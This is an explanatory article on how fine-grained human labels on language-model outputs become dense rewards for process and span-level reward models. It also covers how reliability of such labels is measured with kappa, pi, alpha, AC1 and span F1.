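# How reliable are fine-grained human labels used for dense rewards?

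## What fine-grained human labels are and how they become rewards

A fine-grained human label is a person's judgment about one part of a text, such as a word, phrase, sentence, or step of a worked solution. Developers of large language models collect these labels on text the models wrote and use them to train a second model, called a reward model, which scores new text in place of a person. Developers then use the scores to pick good answers or to change how the first model writes.

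In the more familiar practice, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people give less detailed labels and compare only whole answers. As Lambert (2026) describes it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers start with a model that can follow instructions, collect human preferences between its answers, train a reward model on those preferences, and optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. The reward model gives each answer a single score.

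A sparse reward is a single number given at the end of an output. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and training has to adjust the probability of each one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a simple form of this adjustment, in which the reward, minus a baseline, multiplies a sum of terms, one per token. The same factor applies to every token in the answer, including those that had nothing to do with a mistake, so it is hard to tell which tokens caused the failure. A dense reward arrives at many points within the output, so it can be low at the mistake and high elsewhere. This helps only if someone has correctly identified where the mistake is.

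### The forms a label can take

Take a short arithmetic problem. A school buys 6 boxes of 14 pencils, gives 20 pencils away and shares the rest equally between 2 classes; how many does each class get? A model answers in three steps:

1. The school has 6 × 14 = 84 pencils.
2. After giving 20 away, it has 84 − 20 = 54.
3. Each class gets 54 ÷ 2 = 27.

Step 2 contains an error. The result should be 64, and the right answer is 32. Another example is an answer to a factual question about the Danube: "The Danube rises in the Black Forest in Germany. It passes through Vienna and Prague, and it ends in the Black Sea." Prague is on a different river.

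| Form of label | Pencil solution | Danube answer |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict on the whole output | wrong | contains an error |
| Verdict per step | 1 right, 2 wrong, 3 debatable | |
| First-error label | step 2 | |
| Marked span with an error type | | "Prague": false fact |
| Verdict per sentence | | first right, second wrong |

Step 3 is debatable because its arithmetic is correct (54 ÷ 2 is 27) but it starts from a wrong number. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test set of 3,400 mathematical solutions in which experts located the errors, avoids this difficulty by asking annotators only for the earliest wrong step. It counts steps from zero and uses −1 for a solution with no error, so the pencil solution would be labelled 1. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), the source of the PRM800K dataset, asked annotators to judge each step,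 but in the main phase of the work it ended the task at the first bad one.

Even a single verdict per step needs careful definition. Lightman and colleagues asked annotators to label each step positive, negative or neutral. Their main text uses "neutral" for an ambiguous step, one that is subtly misleading, or valid but a poor idea. Their labelling instructions define it as a correct, easily checked step that makes no progress towards the solution. A step that merely repeated "the school has 84 pencils" would be neutral under the instructions and arguably positive under the main text.

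The boundaries of a step are fixed before the annotator starts. A span is a stretch of text whose start and end the annotator chooses, so annotators must decide where the error lies as well as judge the text. Three people who notice the same falsehood might mark "Prague", "Vienna and Prague", and the whole clause. Content analysts, who code newspapers and transcripts for social research, call this choice of boundaries unitizing. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) recorded each judgment as an error type, a first token and a last token. Their types were irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text; incorrect or unverifiable facts; and missing information, which annotators could assign only to the whole output because an omission has no location.

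A project can collect sentence labels directly or derive them from spans. Wu and colleagues derived them, counting a sentence as containing a factual error if any span marked with that type overlaps it. This removes the boundary dispute over "Prague", because all three annotators marked an error in the same sentence. It also loses information, because the error label now covers the true clause about the Black Sea. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, report the same tradeoff from an interview with a researcher who coded trial transcripts for gender stereotypes. The researcher's team enlarged the unit of text to raise agreement, and afterwards a remark that a witness heard three times counted only once. Higher agreement on larger units may therefore reflect an easier question rather than better annotators.

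### From label to training target

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution. Lambert gives the usual training objective, a classification loss, which in slightly changed notation is

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,s,c)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i \log p_\phi(s_i \mid x, s_{<i}) + (1-c_i)\log\big(1-p_\phi(s_i \mid x, s_{<i})\big)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of labelled solutions, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. Each solution $s$ to a problem $x$ has $n$ labelled steps, where $s_i$ is the $i$-th step and $s_{<i}$ is all the steps before it. The list of human labels is $c$, with $c_i = 1$ if the annotator called step $i$ right and 0 if wrong. The reward model has parameters $\phi$, and $p_\phi(s_i \mid x, s_{<i})$ is the probability it gives to step $i$ being right. Training adjusts $\phi$ to lower $\mathcal{L}$.

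The reward model reads every token, but the loss is computed at only one position per step, usually the line break or special token that closes it. All other positions hold a dummy value that the loss skips. For the pencil solution, labelled up to its first error, there are two targets: 1 at the end of step 1 and 0 at the end of step 2. Suppose the untrained PRM gives step 2 a probability of 0.9. That adds −ln(0.1), about 2.3, to the loss, and if training lowers the probability to 0.2, the contribution falls to about 0.22. The formula is the same whether or not the label is correct, so if the annotator had missed the error and written 1, the contributions would be about 0.11 at 0.9 and 1.6 at 0.2, and training would favour the higher probability, which is wrong.

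First-error labels lead to nearly the same objective. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) writes the log-probability of a first error at step $j$ as the log-probability that step $j$ is wrong plus the log-probabilities that all earlier steps are right. The sum does not include steps after $j$. An annotator who places the first error one step late therefore corrupts two targets. The wrong step is labeled "right", and the next step, which should have no target, is labeled "wrong".

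Gadetsky and colleagues also point out that some researchers use "process reward model" to mean a model that estimates the chance that a partial solution will end in the correct answer. Human step labels are instead targets for predicting whether each step is correct. The two can differ because a correct step may not lead to the answer, and a solver may recover from a wrong one.

An outcome reward model (ORM) is trained only on whether the whole solution, or just its final answer, is right. In the version Lambert treats as standard, developers copy that one verdict onto every token and apply the same kind of loss to each. Step 1 of the pencil solution therefore gets the target "wrong" along with everything else, even though it is correct. Conversely, when faulty reasoning reaches the right answer, the faulty steps get the target "right". Zheng and colleagues found errors in 3.5% of the correctly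 answered solutions to grade-school problems in ProcessBench, but in 51.8% of those to problems from Omni-MATH, its hardest subset. The solutions came from open models from 2024 and earlier. An advantage of ORMs is that a computer can check a final answer against a key without an annotator.

Steps have no equally simple check. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) calls obtaining reliable step labels without exhaustive human annotation the central challenge for PRMs, and *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) groups the sources of these labels into humans, automatic methods and combinations of the two. Gadetsky and colleagues train a PRM without any human labels, but they still test it on ProcessBench, which uses error positions marked by experts. Human labels therefore matter even to developers who no longer train on them.

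Marked spans take a slightly different route. Wu and colleagues trained one reward model for each error type. For facts, the model classifies each sentence as containing an error or not, and its score is −1 or +1 accordingly. Annotators did not check text for factual errors once they had marked it irrelevant, so the factual model's loss leaves out sentences that carry only an irrelevance mark; an absent judgment there does not mean "true". During later training of the language model, each score becomes a reward on the last token of its segment:

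$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{L_k} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k\, R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log\frac{P_\theta(a_t \mid x, a_{<t})}{P_{\mathrm{init}}(a_t \mid x, a_{<t})}$$

In this formula, $r_t$ is the reward for $a_t$, the token at position $t$; $a_{<t}$ are the tokens before it, $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is the output. There are $K$ error types, and $w_k$ is the weight the developers attach to type $k$. For each type, the output divides into $L_k$ segments, the $j$-th of which ends at position $T_j^k$. $R_k(x,y,j)$ is the score for segment $j$ from the reward model for type $k$. The indicator $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The last term is a penalty of strength $\beta$ that compares the token's probability under the language model in training, $P_\theta$, with its probability under the model before this training, $P_{\mathrm{init}}$.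 This penalty keeps the model from producing odd but high-scoring text.

Wu and colleagues gave factual errors a weight of 0.5. Leaving the penalty and the other error types aside, an accurate reward model would place +0.5 on the full stop after "Germany" and −0.5 on the full stop after "Black Sea". With a sparse reward, the whole score would sit on the final token and every other position would get zero. Even the dense reward does not fall on "Prague". It identifies the sentence at fault, but the learning algorithm still has to determine which tokens in that sentence were responsible. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) treats density as a matter of degree, with segment-level rewards falling between one score per response and one score per token.

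### Selection and reinforcement learning

One of the two main uses of a finished reward model is best-of-N selection, which leaves the language model unchanged. Developers sample N outputs to the same prompt, score them all and keep the one with the highest score. A PRM gives several scores per solution, so developers must first combine them. Lightman and colleagues multiply them, so step scores of 0.98, 0.20 and 0.70 give about 0.14, while three scores of 0.95 give about 0.86. Under multiplication, one mistakenly low score can give a sound solution a low total. Taking the mean, which Lambert lists among the alternatives, reduces the effect of a low score, whether the score is mistaken or reflects a real error.

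Reinforcement learning uses rewards to change the model. The model writes an output, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm makes tokens more probable if they brought more reward than expected and less probable if they brought less. Wu and colleagues used their segment rewards this way, whereas Lightman and colleagues deliberately used their reward model only to select among outputs.

### Reliability, accuracy and validity

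Both formulas take the human label as given. Whether that is reasonable depends first on reliability, the degree to which independent annotators following the same instructions produce the same labels. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, describe a test in which several people independently label the same units from common instructions, and the researcher checks whether their labels match within a tolerable margin. Asking one person twice is a weaker test because, as Artstein (2017) observes in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, people may remember their earlier answers. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers, of which only 56 reported doing this.

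Accuracy, meaning how well labels match a trusted standard, would be stronger evidence than reliability, meaning how well annotators agree. But Krippendorff's *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide to using a text-coding program to measure agreement, explains that researchers usually settle for reliability because such standards are rarely available, and one that covered all the data would make annotators unnecessary. Projects therefore measure agreement, which doesn't guarantee that the labels are correct.

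Annotators can agree and still be wrong. If two annotators both believe that the Danube flows through Prague, they will leave the phrase unmarked and give the reward model a false "no error" label. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, illustrate the problem with two witnesses who share a prejudice. It is safer to infer error from disagreement, because if annotators often contradict each other on a question that has one right answer, many of their labels must be wrong. Artstein allows that a statistical model may still recover the right label from an unreliable process, but only if each item has several judgments.

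Validity is the degree to which labels record what they are meant to record, and labels can lack it even when they are reliable and accurate. Suppose the instructions tell annotators to call a step wrong only if it contains a miscalculation. Annotators might all follow this identically and match an answer key written under the same instructions, so reliability and accuracy would both look perfect. Yet a step that assumes what it ought to prove would pass. The same step would fail under the instructions used by Zheng and colleagues, who count unwarranted assumptions and missing justifications as errors. If the reward is meant to encourage sound reasoning, the narrower labels are invalid however consistently people apply them.

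Artstein reports that researchers commonly have several annotators label a sample and, once agreement there is high enough, give each remaining item to one annotator. This is economical, and defensible if the sample resembles the rest. Without such a sample, labels from one annotator per item may be excellent, but their reliability is unmeasured, and nobody can tell which of them a second annotator would have reversed. Planting questions with known answers among the real ones helps catch careless work, but it measures accuracy on the planted questions, not agreement on the rest.

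Before labeling begins, a project chooses the unit of text to be judged, such as a step in a solution. Zheng and colleagues found that models divided their solutions into steps so inconsistently that the researchers had another language model redraw the boundaries before the experts began. Annotators then judge these units or mark their own spans. If several people judge the same text, the project merges their answers into one label. A reward model learns to predict these labels for text no annotator has seen. Its predictions, including any mistakes inherited from the labels, determine which output a user receives or which tokens the language model becomes more likely to write.

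## Measuring agreement when the steps are fixed in advance

If a project fixes the steps before labelling, two annotators judge the same units, and the simplest measure of reliability is the share of units on which their verdicts match. This is called percent agreement, or observed agreement, and is written $A_o$. Suppose Ana and Ben judge 100 steps. They both call the same 80 steps right and the same 6 wrong. Ana alone calls another 10 wrong, and Ben alone calls the remaining 4 wrong. They agree on 86 steps, so $A_o$ is 0.86.

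Some of that agreement would have arisen even if neither had read the steps. Ana called 16 steps wrong in all and Ben 10, and if they had scattered those verdicts at random, most steps would still have received "right" from both. Artstein and Poesio give the correction that the standard coefficients share:

$$\text{coefficient} = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}$$

Here $A_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The numerator is the observed agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. The coefficients differ mainly in how they define chance agreement.

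### What counts as chance

Cohen's kappa (κ) is for two annotators who have both labelled every item; the researcher has to leave out any item that one of them skipped. Chance here means that the annotators label at random, but each keeps their own rate of calling steps wrong. If those rates are $p_A$ and $p_B$, then

$$A_e^{\kappa} = p_A\,p_B + (1-p_A)(1-p_B)$$

For Ana and Ben this is 0.16 × 0.10 + 0.84 × 0.90 = 0.772, and kappa is 0.088 / 0.228, or about 0.39.

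Scott's pi (π) also needs two complete sets of labels, but its chance model has both annotators drawing from one pooled distribution. With $p$ as the average of the two rates,

$$A_e^{\pi} = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

For Ana and Ben, $p$ = 0.13, which gives an expected agreement of 0.774 and a pi of about 0.38. Kappa and pi are usually this close. They differ more when one annotator is much stricter than the other, because kappa attributes part of the resulting disagreement to chance. Artstein and Poesio prefer pi for judging a labelling procedure. When most items get only one annotator's label, a difference in strictness makes the labels inconsistent and should count against them.

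Fleiss' kappa, despite its name, extends Scott's pi to more annotators. With $N$ items, $m$ annotators per item, and $n_{ik}$ annotators giving item $i$ the label $k$,

$$A_o = \frac{1}{N\,m(m-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{k} n_{ik}(n_{ik}-1), \qquad A_e = \sum_k \left(\frac{n_k}{Nm}\right)^2$$

where $n_k$ counts how often label $k$ occurs overall. If two of three annotators call a step wrong and the third calls it right, one of the three possible pairs agrees, and the step contributes 1/3. Every item must have the same number of labels, though different people may supply them.

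Krippendorff's alpha (α) drops that requirement. Hayes and Krippendorff recommend it as the standard measure because it works with any number of annotators, any sample size and incomplete data. It starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}, \qquad D_o = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{c}\sum_{k} o_{ck}\,\delta^2_{ck}, \qquad D_e = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{c}\sum_{k} n_c\,n_k\,\delta^2_{ck}$$

$D_o$ is the disagreement within items, and $D_e$ is the disagreement between labels drawn at random from the whole pool. The distance $\delta^2_{ck}$ between labels $c$ and $k$ is 0 if they match and, for unordered categories, 1 if they differ. $o_{ck}$ is the weighted count of ordered pairs of labels $c$ and $k$ on the same item. Each pair from an item with $m_u$ labels has weight $1/(m_u-1)$, so that every label counts once. $n$ is the total number of labels, excluding those on items with only one label,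 which form no pairs.

For two annotators and plain categories, alpha is nearly the same as pi. On Ana and Ben's labels, alpha is 0.384 and pi is 0.381. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a recent guide to choosing among these measures, mistakenly equates alpha with Cohen's kappa in this case. The gap between alpha and pi is a correction for small samples. In an example from *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011), two people agree on 6 of 10 items, and alpha is 0.095, while pi would be 0.048.

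### Rare errors and the prevalence problem

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues compared ways of training a language model on grade-school arithmetic. To see how often a correct final answer came with faulty reasoning, they had two raters check the solutions to 200 correctly answered problems per system. For each system, they reported the share of solutions in which both raters found an error and the share in which at least one did.

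Pi can be calculated from the share of solutions that both raters flagged and the share that at least one flagged. When a fine-tuned model chose its answers by majority vote over many samples, these shares were 4.8% and 18.0%, so the raters disagreed on 13.2% of solutions and agreed on 86.8%. The average rater flagged 11.4%, halfway between the two shares, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.114² + 0.886² = 0.798, and pi is about 0.35. When a PRM picked the solutions instead, the two shares fell to 0.5% and 6.5%. Agreement rose to 94%, but pi fell to about 0.11.

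The table adds two more of Uesato and colleagues' systems and two measures discussed below. They published only the first two columns; the others are calculated from their rounded figures.

| System | Both flag | Either flags | Raw agreement | Pi | AC1 | Agreement on "error" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, majority vote | 4.8% | 18.0% | 86.8% | 0.35 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| Fine-tuned, PRM selects | 0.5% | 6.5% | 94.0% | 0.11 | 0.94 | 0.14 |
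| Prompted with examples, then trained with an ORM | 2.6% | 8.4% | 94.2% | 0.44 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Fine-tuned, then trained with an ORM | 0.0% | 6.8% | 93.2% | −0.04 | 0.93 | 0.00 |

The verdicts are on whole solutions, so two raters who object to different steps count as agreeing. The shares also do not identify which rater raised each flag, so they can be used to calculate pi but not Cohen's kappa. For the whole evaluation, Uesato and colleagues report 87% agreement and a Cohen's kappa of 0.34.

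Pi is lower in the second row than in the first because of prevalence, the share of units labeled "error". When errors are rare, two raters who flagged solutions at random at that low rate would agree on nearly everything. Expected agreement rises from 0.80 in the first row to 0.93 in the second, leaving only 0.07 for agreement beyond chance. A disagreement rate of 6% eliminates most of that margin.

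This can happen without any change in the raters. Two raters might each catch 80% of the solutions that contain an error and wrongly flag 3% of the sound ones, independently of each other. If 30% of solutions contain an error, they agree on 86% of all solutions and pi is 0.65. If only 3% contain an error, the same raters agree on 93% and pi is 0.34.

Artstein and Poesio argue that the lower figure reflects a real difference in reliability, because reliability means being able to tell the categories apart, and someone who passed everything without looking would also agree with a colleague most of the time. Among the imaginary raters, for example, 92% of flags are correct when errors are common, but only 45% are correct when errors are rare, because false alarms then outnumber real catches. Someone training a reward model on those flags would have good reason to prefer the first set, despite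 its lower raw agreement. However, the "right" labels are more accurate in the second set, which pi does not show.

Rarer errors do not always mean a lower coefficient. In the third row of the table, the raters flagged about half as many solutions as in the first, yet pi is higher. Small samples may account for some of these differences. In the second row, both raters flagged one of the 200 solutions, and twelve others were flagged by only one rater. If the other rater had also flagged one of those twelve, pi would be 0.24. If one rater had missed the solution they both flagged, pi would be −0.03. Either change would move raw agreement by half a percentage point.

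### Gwet's AC1 and agreement on the error label

Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, proposes AC1 as a more stable alternative to pi and kappa. It uses the same general formula but, for two labels, takes expected agreement to be $2p(1-p)$. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, explain that Gwet assumes raters are sure about some items and toss a fair coin for others, and counts agreement as chance only when it involves a coin toss. A toss produces agreement half the time, so chance agreement is half the share of items on which at least one rater guessed. That share can't be observed, so Gwet approximates it by $4p(1-p)$, which is 1 when the two labels are equally common and close to 0 when one dominates.

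AC1 therefore stays high when errors are rare, as the table shows. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, a 2026 paper on grading by people and language models, reports a similar case. Annotators answered "yes" to one question only 11.8% of the time, and for that question Fleiss' kappa is 0.411 and AC1 is 0.846.

But $2p(1-p)$ is also the probability that two independent raters with the same rate of flagging will *disagree*, and Vach and Gerke find it counterintuitive to compare observed agreement with that. As a result, raters with no ability can score well. Two people who each flagged a random 3.5% of solutions would have an AC1 of about 0.93, almost the same as the 0.94 in the second row. In the last row, the raters never flagged the same solution, and AC1 is still 0.93. Vach and Gerke also work out the case of two raters who each say "positive" 90% of the time and disagree as often as those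 rates allow. Their AC1 is 0.76, while their kappa is −0.11.

Experimental evidence supports AC1. Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, asked more than 300 people to judge the lengths of bars whose true lengths the researchers knew. This let them estimate how much agreement came from guessing, and they defined true reliability as the remaining agreement. They assembled the judgments into 384 sessions that varied in difficulty, number of categories and how lopsided the right answers were. Percent agreement predicted true reliability best, accounting for 84% of its variation, followed by AC1 with 72%. Pi, kappa and alpha each accounted for only 31%. In sessions where one answer was right 99% of the time, true reliability averaged 0.56, while pi averaged 0.04.

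This is strong evidence against pi, but it may not apply to error labels. The researchers created the lopsided sessions by resampling judgments they had already collected, so the raters had little reason to default to the common answer. An annotator who has just read forty correct steps in a row has more reason to assume the next one is correct too. Percent agreement and AC1 cannot distinguish careful approval from such inattention. Zhao and colleagues call for replications before anyone abandons the older coefficients.

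The other response is to look at the "error" label alone. If both raters flag a share $a$ of the items and exactly one flags a share $b$, positive agreement is

$$\frac{2a}{2a+b}$$

Agreement can also be measured as the probability that, when one rater has flagged an item, the other has flagged it too. This probability is 0.42 and 0.14 in the first two rows of the table. Artstein and Poesio show that pi comes close to it when one label is rare, so the two fall together. The advantage of this measure is that it is easy to interpret. The 0.42 for the first system means that the other rater also flagged fewer than half of the errors that one rater reported.

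Positive agreement is not corrected for chance. Two raters flagging steps at random would score $p$, which is negligible at 3.5% but substantial if half the steps are wrong. Positive agreement also ignores every step that both annotators passed, although a PRM trains on those steps too. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, compare this to aircraft engineers working through a checklist of possible defects. Most boxes should stay empty, and agreement on the empty boxes is useful if the engineers actually checked for those defects. They advise researchers to choose their main coefficient before seeing the results and to report it with raw agreement, prevalence, and positive and negative agreement for each label.

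### Agreement on the first error

The strictest way to score first-error labels is exact match, which treats each step position, and "no error", as a separate category. Uesato and colleagues did this for the labels that trained their PRM. They had selected 21 annotators from 91 candidates by testing them on solutions where three of the researchers agreed on the first major mistake, and they collected second labels for 20% of the training problems. Four of the 21 agreed with the other annotators less than 75% of the time. Manual checks showed that these four were usually wrong when they disagreed with the others, and the researchers discarded their ratings, which made up 21% of the labelled data. The remaining annotators chose the same first wrong step in 92% of cases, with a kappa of 0.915.

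Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is slightly too high, because they measured agreement on the same doubly labelled problems they had used to decide which annotators to remove. They expect the effect to be small because annotators tended to be either clearly good or clearly bad. Even so, 0.915 describes only the labels that remained after this filtering, and researchers who skip it should not expect the same figure.

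Kappa was much lower, at 0.34, in Uesato and colleagues' evaluation, although raw agreement was 87%, compared with 92% when annotators chose positions. They attribute the drop in agreement to the material, because solutions with a wrong final answer tend to contain plain mistakes, whereas those with a right answer are faulty in subtler ways. The form of the question also affects kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Two people choosing positions at random would seldom pick the same one, and the published figures imply an expected agreement of at most about 12%, compared with about 80% for the yes-or-no verdicts in the evaluation.

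Exact match counts a dispute between steps 2 and 3 the same as one between steps 2 and 7. Alpha can give partial credit if $\delta^2$ is the squared difference between positions, which makes the first dispute count 1 and the second 25. "No error" then needs a position too, and one past the last step works better than the −1 that ProcessBench uses. ProcessBench numbers steps from zero, so −1 would put "no error" right next to "the first step is wrong". Uesato and colleagues turned each first-error label into step labels by marking every step before the mistake correct and every step from there on incorrect. Under that rule, the distance between two positions is the number of steps the annotators label differently.

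Researchers should decide in advance how to measure the distance between labels, since the choice changes the result. In one of Krippendorff's examples, the same labels give an alpha of 0.743 when treated as categories, 0.815 as ranks and 0.849 as numbers. Long solutions also allow larger distances than short ones, so a few of them can dominate a coefficient based on squared differences. Reporting exact matches and the typical distance separately avoids hiding this. Spans whose boundaries annotators choose freely need other coefficients.

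### Confidence intervals and whole solutions

After the cleaning, Uesato and colleagues had 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions, or about six per solution. The labels within a solution were not independent, because one decision about the first mistake determined all of them. If one annotator puts the first mistake at step 2 of an eight-step solution and another finds none, that single difference produces seven disagreements. Projects that collect a verdict for each step have a milder version of the same problem, since an annotator who misreads the question may misjudge every step that follows.

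A confidence interval that treats the steps as independent will therefore be too narrow. In the extreme case, where the labels within a solution are perfectly correlated, it would be about 2.5 times too narrow for a dataset of this shape (the square root of 9,856 / 1,560). A bootstrap that resamples whole solutions corrects this. The researcher randomly draws, with replacement, as many solutions as the doubly labelled sample contains, keeping all of both annotators' labels for each one, and recomputes the coefficient. They repeat this a few thousand times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. When several solutions answer the same problem, as most did here, resampling problems is safer.

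For the evaluation verdicts in the table, each solution is already a single unit. This procedure gives intervals of roughly 0.15 to 0.55 for the first pi (0.35) and −0.05 to 0.4 for the second (0.11). The intervals overlap, so the drop in pi is weak evidence that the raters agreed less about the better system.

Gwet, in *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa*, shows that the variance formula in several statistics packages is invalid for confidence intervals. Resampling the solutions also leaves out uncertainty about the annotators. A different seventeen people might have agreed more or less than the seventeen who remained in Uesato and colleagues' pool. Gwet (2008), in *Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters*, finds that the usual methods generally omit this uncertainty.

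### What the cut-offs mean

Researchers often judge a coefficient by two thresholds from Krippendorff, 0.800 for good reliability and 0.667 as the lowest value that supports tentative conclusions. He proposed them for content analysis, where researchers hand-code texts to test claims about them. Unreliable coding there can hide a real correlation between two variables. Artstein and Poesio recount that his original wording about 0.667 was very cautious, and that he later called even 0.800 "a pretty low standard".

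Landis and Koch proposed the other common scale in 1977, and medical researchers use it widely. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* lists its bands as poor (up to 0), slight (up to 0.20), fair (up to 0.40), moderate (up to 0.60), substantial (up to 0.80) and almost perfect (above 0.80). Landis and Koch admitted that the divisions were arbitrary. A kappa of 0.70 is "substantial" on their scale but supports only tentative conclusions on Krippendorff's.

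The effect of prevalence on these coefficients is a good reason to distrust any fixed threshold. The imaginary raters described earlier moved from "substantial" to "fair" because prevalence changed, with no change in their skill. The choice of coefficient can also move a result across a threshold. Artstein and Poesio constructed an example in which the same labels give a pi of 0.7995 and a kappa of 0.8013, on either side of 0.80, though they say it took a lot of experimentation to find one. The gap can be much larger with AC1. In the second row of the table, agreement would be "slight" by pi and "almost perfect" by AC1. Vach and Gerke reject the use of Landis and Koch's terms for AC1.

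James reports a further objection, that one threshold is too rigid for tasks that differ in complexity and subjectivity. A cut-off still has some use if a project commits to it beforehand, because researchers then can't decide afterwards that whatever agreement they got was good enough. But neither Krippendorff nor Landis and Koch had reward models in mind, and an alpha of 0.8 does not show whether the remaining disagreements are random or follow a pattern that a model could learn.

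## Measuring agreement when annotators choose the spans

Suppose a model answers a question about the Danube with two sentences: "The Danube then passes through Lake Geneva near Ulm. It later reaches the Black Sea in eastern Romania." Each sentence has ten tokens if we count each word and each full stop as one token. The Danube does not flow near Lake Geneva. One annotator, Ana, marks "Lake Geneva" as false (tokens 6–7), while another, Ben, marks "passes through Lake Geneva near Ulm" (tokens 4–9). They noticed the same mistake but chose different boundaries. Common agreement measures give this pair of marks scores ranging from 0 to 1.

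### Why kappa does not apply directly

Kappa compares two annotators' labels on a list of items fixed before they start. When annotators choose the spans, they also decide how many items there are and where they lie. Ana and Ben each marked one span, the two spans differ, and there is no definite count of the spans they both left unmarked. Kappa needs that count because it measures agreement on "no error" as well as on "error". *Annotation of Emotion Carriers in Personal Narratives* (2020), in which people selected the words that carry emotion in a story, rejects kappa for this reason. Listing every possible span doesn't help. A 20-token text contains 210 of them, and Ana and Ben both leave 208 unmarked, so raw agreement is 99% and kappa is just below zero.

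A common workaround is to treat each token as an item labelled "marked" or "unmarked" so that kappa can be computed. Mathet, Widlöcher and Métivier (2015), in *The Unified and Holistic Method Gamma (γ) for Inter-Annotator Agreement Measure*, object that this changes the data. Two errors side by side become indistinguishable from one long error. Overlooking a one-token error counts the same as placing a boundary one token too far to the right. Text that nobody marked counts as agreement. And because each token has only one label, an annotator cannot mark a phrase as false inside a longer passage marked as irrelevant.

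### The simple measures on one example

Span F1 avoids counting unmarked spans. The researcher treats one annotator's spans as predictions and the other's as the answer key. Precision is the share of predicted spans that are in the key, recall is the share of key spans that were predicted, and F1 is their harmonic mean. Swapping the annotators swaps precision and recall but leaves F1 unchanged. If a match requires identical boundaries, Ana and Ben have no matches and F1 is 0.

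Intersection over union, also called the Jaccard index, gives credit for partial overlap. Two tokens are in both spans and six are in at least one, so it is 2/6, or 0.33. Token F1 uses the same overlap but divides by the combined length of the two spans:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 2}{2 + 6} = 0.50$$

Token-level F1 is the positive agreement of the previous section, with tokens as the items. An intersection over union of $J$ always corresponds to an F1 of $2J/(1+J)$. *ClaimPT* (2026), a dataset of claims marked in Portuguese news articles, reports an intersection over union of 33.65% and an F1 of 0.5036 for the same annotations. The difference between the two figures comes entirely from the formula and does not reflect anything about the annotators.

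Ana and Ben both marked the same 2 tokens, Ben alone marked 4 more, and neither marked the other 14. Observed agreement is 16/20, or 0.80. Ana marked 10% of the tokens and Ben 30%, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.66. Token-level kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.66)/(1 − 0.66), or about 0.41. If the researcher converts the spans to sentence labels, the annotators agree completely, since both flagged the first sentence and neither flagged the second.

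The same two marks have received agreement scores of 0, 0.33, 0.41, 0.50 and 1. Most of that range comes from the choice of unit, so a span agreement score means little unless the unit is stated. The most useful unit is the one the reward model will train on. Wu and colleagues trained their factual reward model on sentence labels, and for that purpose Ana's and Ben's labels are interchangeable. If a developer rewarded individual tokens, their labels would conflict on four of the six tokens that at least one of them marked.

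Using larger units can make a small difference in span boundaries affect agreement more. If Ben's selection extended two tokens further, to the word "It", token F1 would fall only from 0.50 to 0.40. But his span would then touch the second sentence, and under the rule that any overlap flags a sentence, he and Ana would disagree on half the sentences.

Real annotations show the same sensitivity. In *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026), annotators marked separate arguments in citizens' contributions to public consultations. F1 was 0.72 when a match required the shared text to make up at least half of each span, and 0.42 when it required perfect alignment. But in *Mining Legal Arguments in U.S. Corporate Case Law* (2026), converting spans to sentences barely changed an alpha coefficient computed over characters. The legal passages were things like background facts and rules, which probably run to whole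 sentences, so their edges were a small part of the text.

Names such as "relaxed" and "soft" F1 can refer to different measures in different papers. *MultiGraSCCo* (2026), a dataset of personal identifiers, counts any overlap between spans with the same label as a relaxed match, so Ana and Ben would score 1. They would score 0 under the half-overlap rule because the shared text is only a third of Ben's span. In the legal dataset, "soft" F1 gives partial credit for boundaries. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), which compares people and language models at marking spans, gives partial credit in every version of F1 and uses "soft" to mean that the error types need not match. It also measures overlap in characters, which would lower Ana and Ben's 0.50 to 0.48.

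None of these F1 scores corrects for chance agreement. Researchers often justify this by pointing out that marked text is rare, so two people marking at random would seldom overlap. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Agreement by Chance for Sequence Annotation*, show that chance agreement becomes negligible in long texts with few marks. To estimate it in other cases, they propose a random model that keeps the number and lengths of each annotator's spans and treats every possible placement as equally likely.

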